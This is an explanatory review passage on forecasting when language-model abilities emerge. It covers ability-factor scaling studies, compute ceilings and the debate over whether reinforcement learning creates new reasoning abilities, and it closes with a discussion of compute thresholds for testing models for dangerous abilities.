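Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² operations) and tested them on 30 models trained with more. Scores on all four tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the ability factors predicted the stronger models' scores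 much better than compute did.

For the two arithmetic tasks, the team had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of the original, because too many models below the original limit already had near-perfect scores. It also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to derive the factors, since word problems contain arithmetic. So a limit on compute didn't reliably separate models with the ability from models without it. The team says it could often forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. Those forecasts started after the onset, though closer to it than most others have.

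Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves held up well, and few other forecasts in this field have been tested this way. But the team used each new model's scores on standard benchmarks as inputs, and they stress in a later revision of the paper that their predictions start from those scores, not from compute. The test shows that models with a given level of general ability will be able to unscramble words, but not when a developer will reach that level.

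The method also worked on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps. Using only models with clearly lower scores, it predicted GPT-4's results on both collections and Claude 2's result on one, but these are only three predictions.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns argues that the main factor is largely a stand-in for model size and that the method fits the particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns's own model, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately. Size can't fully account for the factors' predictive power, because they predicted the emergent tasks much better than compute or parameter counts did. Kearns also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 leaderboard models, in which size explained only 25% of the variation in a general ability factor.

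*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests an alternative to Ruan and colleagues' method on a table of public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the entries missing. The new method fills in missing scores more accurately than the older one, which needs nearly complete scores for each model. But the paper recommends the older method for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table, which is the kind of prediction needed to forecast when a new ability will appear.

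### What a given amount of compute can buy

Most released models go through further training after pre-training, and two models built on the same base can end up with very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast the score that 98% of models stay below at each amount of pre-training compute, instead of the average score. They used about 5,000 models with existing scores and tested another 2,400, with releases up to March 2026.

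The ceilings were S-shaped curves meant to sit above 98% of models. The team fitted them to models from one period, usually three months, and checked them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro), the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of that target.

That margin is large, since only 2% of models should beat the ceiling and an error of 2 points could mean that 4% do. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a ceiling that ignored compute. The checks covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so they show that most ceilings are stable over a few months, but not that the ceilings can be extended to larger models.

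Mathematics was the main exception. The table gives the estimated ceiling for 13-billion-parameter models at the start of the data, in 2022, and at the end.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Comparing models by parameter count misses some of the difference between them, because developers now train models of this size on far more text. More text should have helped on both benchmarks, but the ceiling rose much further in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason in base models, which were already close to the ceiling for their compute on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the mathematics test. So most of what a model knows seems to come from pre-training, while its mathematics score seems to depend heavily on what developers do afterwards.

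Some of the rise could come from test questions leaking into the training data. The team checked leading models for this by comparing their scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with those on an older test. The newer models did slightly better than expected, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### One base model, two levels of ability

DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at problems more probable. It did this without first showing the model any worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final result was correct and in the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

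*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 10,400 steps of training after pre-training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model was pre-trained only once, so the same pre-training loss corresponds to both 15.6% and 77.9%. A curve relating pre-training loss to AIME scores therefore means little unless its author says what training followed.

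Reinforcement learning greatly improved an ability that the base model already had, rather than creating a new one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would score about 0.1%, and the base model scored far above that.

The one sudden jump in the training curve came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This change caused both the scores and the length of the answers to jump. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken the jump for an emergent ability.

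### Was the ability already there?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems its base model can already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

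An invented test with two problems shows how the curves can cross.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, problem A | 2% | 80% |
| Success rate per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average score, one attempt | 2% | 40% |
| Average score, 128 attempts | 92% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful on problem A, but it has also removed the rare successes on problem B.

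If this reading is right, forecasters could sample a base model many times before reinforcement learning to see roughly which problems it might solve afterward. This would be another use for counting rare successes, as PassUntil does.

A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the base model rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and to 5 of 6 on AIME, excluding one unclear case. In this small sample, luck alone did not explain its success on most of the problems.

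The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a correct answer by luck. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly supports Yue and colleagues, and reports that a base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for a version trained with prolonged reinforcement learning. But if only a tenth of those attempts ended in a random number from 0 to 999, at least one would match the correct answer to a given problem 56% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence unless somebody checks the reasoning. Programming tests are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern on those tests.

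### Problems the base model never solved

Several replies focus on problems that base models always fail. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested whether a model that reads images could find its way through mazes. On mazes with two or more turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. A model with a success rate of about 0.5% on a single maze could still fail it 512 times in a row, but failing every maze in a whole set is much harder to explain as bad luck.

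*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when a model has new successes. Some of the new successes were probably due to chance, since a problem that the base model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256 without further training.

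A calculation in Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, shows why problems of this kind are hard to learn. In the algorithm DeepSeek used, each attempt i gets an "advantage", which decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward of attempt i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

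Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of eight attempts is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero (in practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem.

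The next table gives the chance that a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, contains at least one success.

| Base model's success rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Two base models with success rates of 1% and 0.01% would both look incapable on a short test, but the first would get a useful group on about one try in seven and the second almost never would. An ability could so seem to appear suddenly after reinforcement learning once pre-training had raised the base model's success rate past some low level. None of these studies varied the base model's pre-training loss to look for such a threshold. A model may also improve on a hard problem by practising easier ones.

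In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training after pre-training can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, but the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do so alone, since the teacher supplied the missing solutions.

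*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, and will usually fail all 256 attempts if given that many. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that seemed out of reach, though it has learned no new kind of step. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain jumps in exact-match scores.

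The largest of these experiments, reported in *Ring-Zero* (2026), also fits both readings. It applied reinforcement learning to a model with about a trillion parameters. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and levelled off, while the score on a single attempt kept climbing. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

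Developers can forecast progress within reinforcement learning to some extent. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues found that scores in a stable training run follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, and they used the early scores in a very long run to predict the later ones. Like the power laws for benchmark scores, this curve describes growth that has already begun.

### Deciding when to test for dangerous abilities

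Governments and developers need a way to decide which models to examine closely, and training compute is attractive because a developer knows it in advance. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can judge with tools such as benchmarks. As adopted in 2024, the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

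By that rule, the largest Llama 3 model, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is well over the limit. A model with 13 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens uses about 10²⁴ operations in pre-training, a tenth of the limit. Yet at this size, the ceiling on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 3% to 94%. Mathematical ability is not itself dangerous, but a hazardous ability that responded to later training in the same way could appear in models far below the limit.

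Among leading models, the one trained with the most compute isn't always the strongest. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a shift of effort towards post-training. GPT-5 still does better on most tests of reasoning. A rule that prioritised models for testing by compute alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

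Compute is a better guide for abilities that depend mainly on knowledge. The ceilings on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were fairly stable from one period to the next, and larger models kept their advantage on MMLU-Pro. A regulator worried about a model's specialist knowledge therefore has more reason to rely on a compute limit than one worried about long chains of reasoning. For openly released models, the ceiling is more relevant than the developer's score, because anyone can download the model and train it further.

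A developer's safety policy can instead set the interval between tests, for example by requiring a full round each time pre-training compute quadruples. That is about the largest increase over which Snell and colleagues successfully forecast an onset on a benchmark, so a longer interval would depend on forecasts that nobody has shown to work. But this policy wouldn't have triggered a test when DeepSeek raised its AIME score by 62 points without any additional pre-training. It would need a second trigger for later training, such as a set amount of reinforcement learning or a rise in scores on related benchmarks.

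A forecast is a better reason to run a test early than to skip it. If a base model solves a hazardous task once in a thousand attempts, its developer has good reason to test again during reinforcement learning. If the model fails all thousand attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and even if the rate were zero, the model might succeed after fine-tuning on a few worked solutions.
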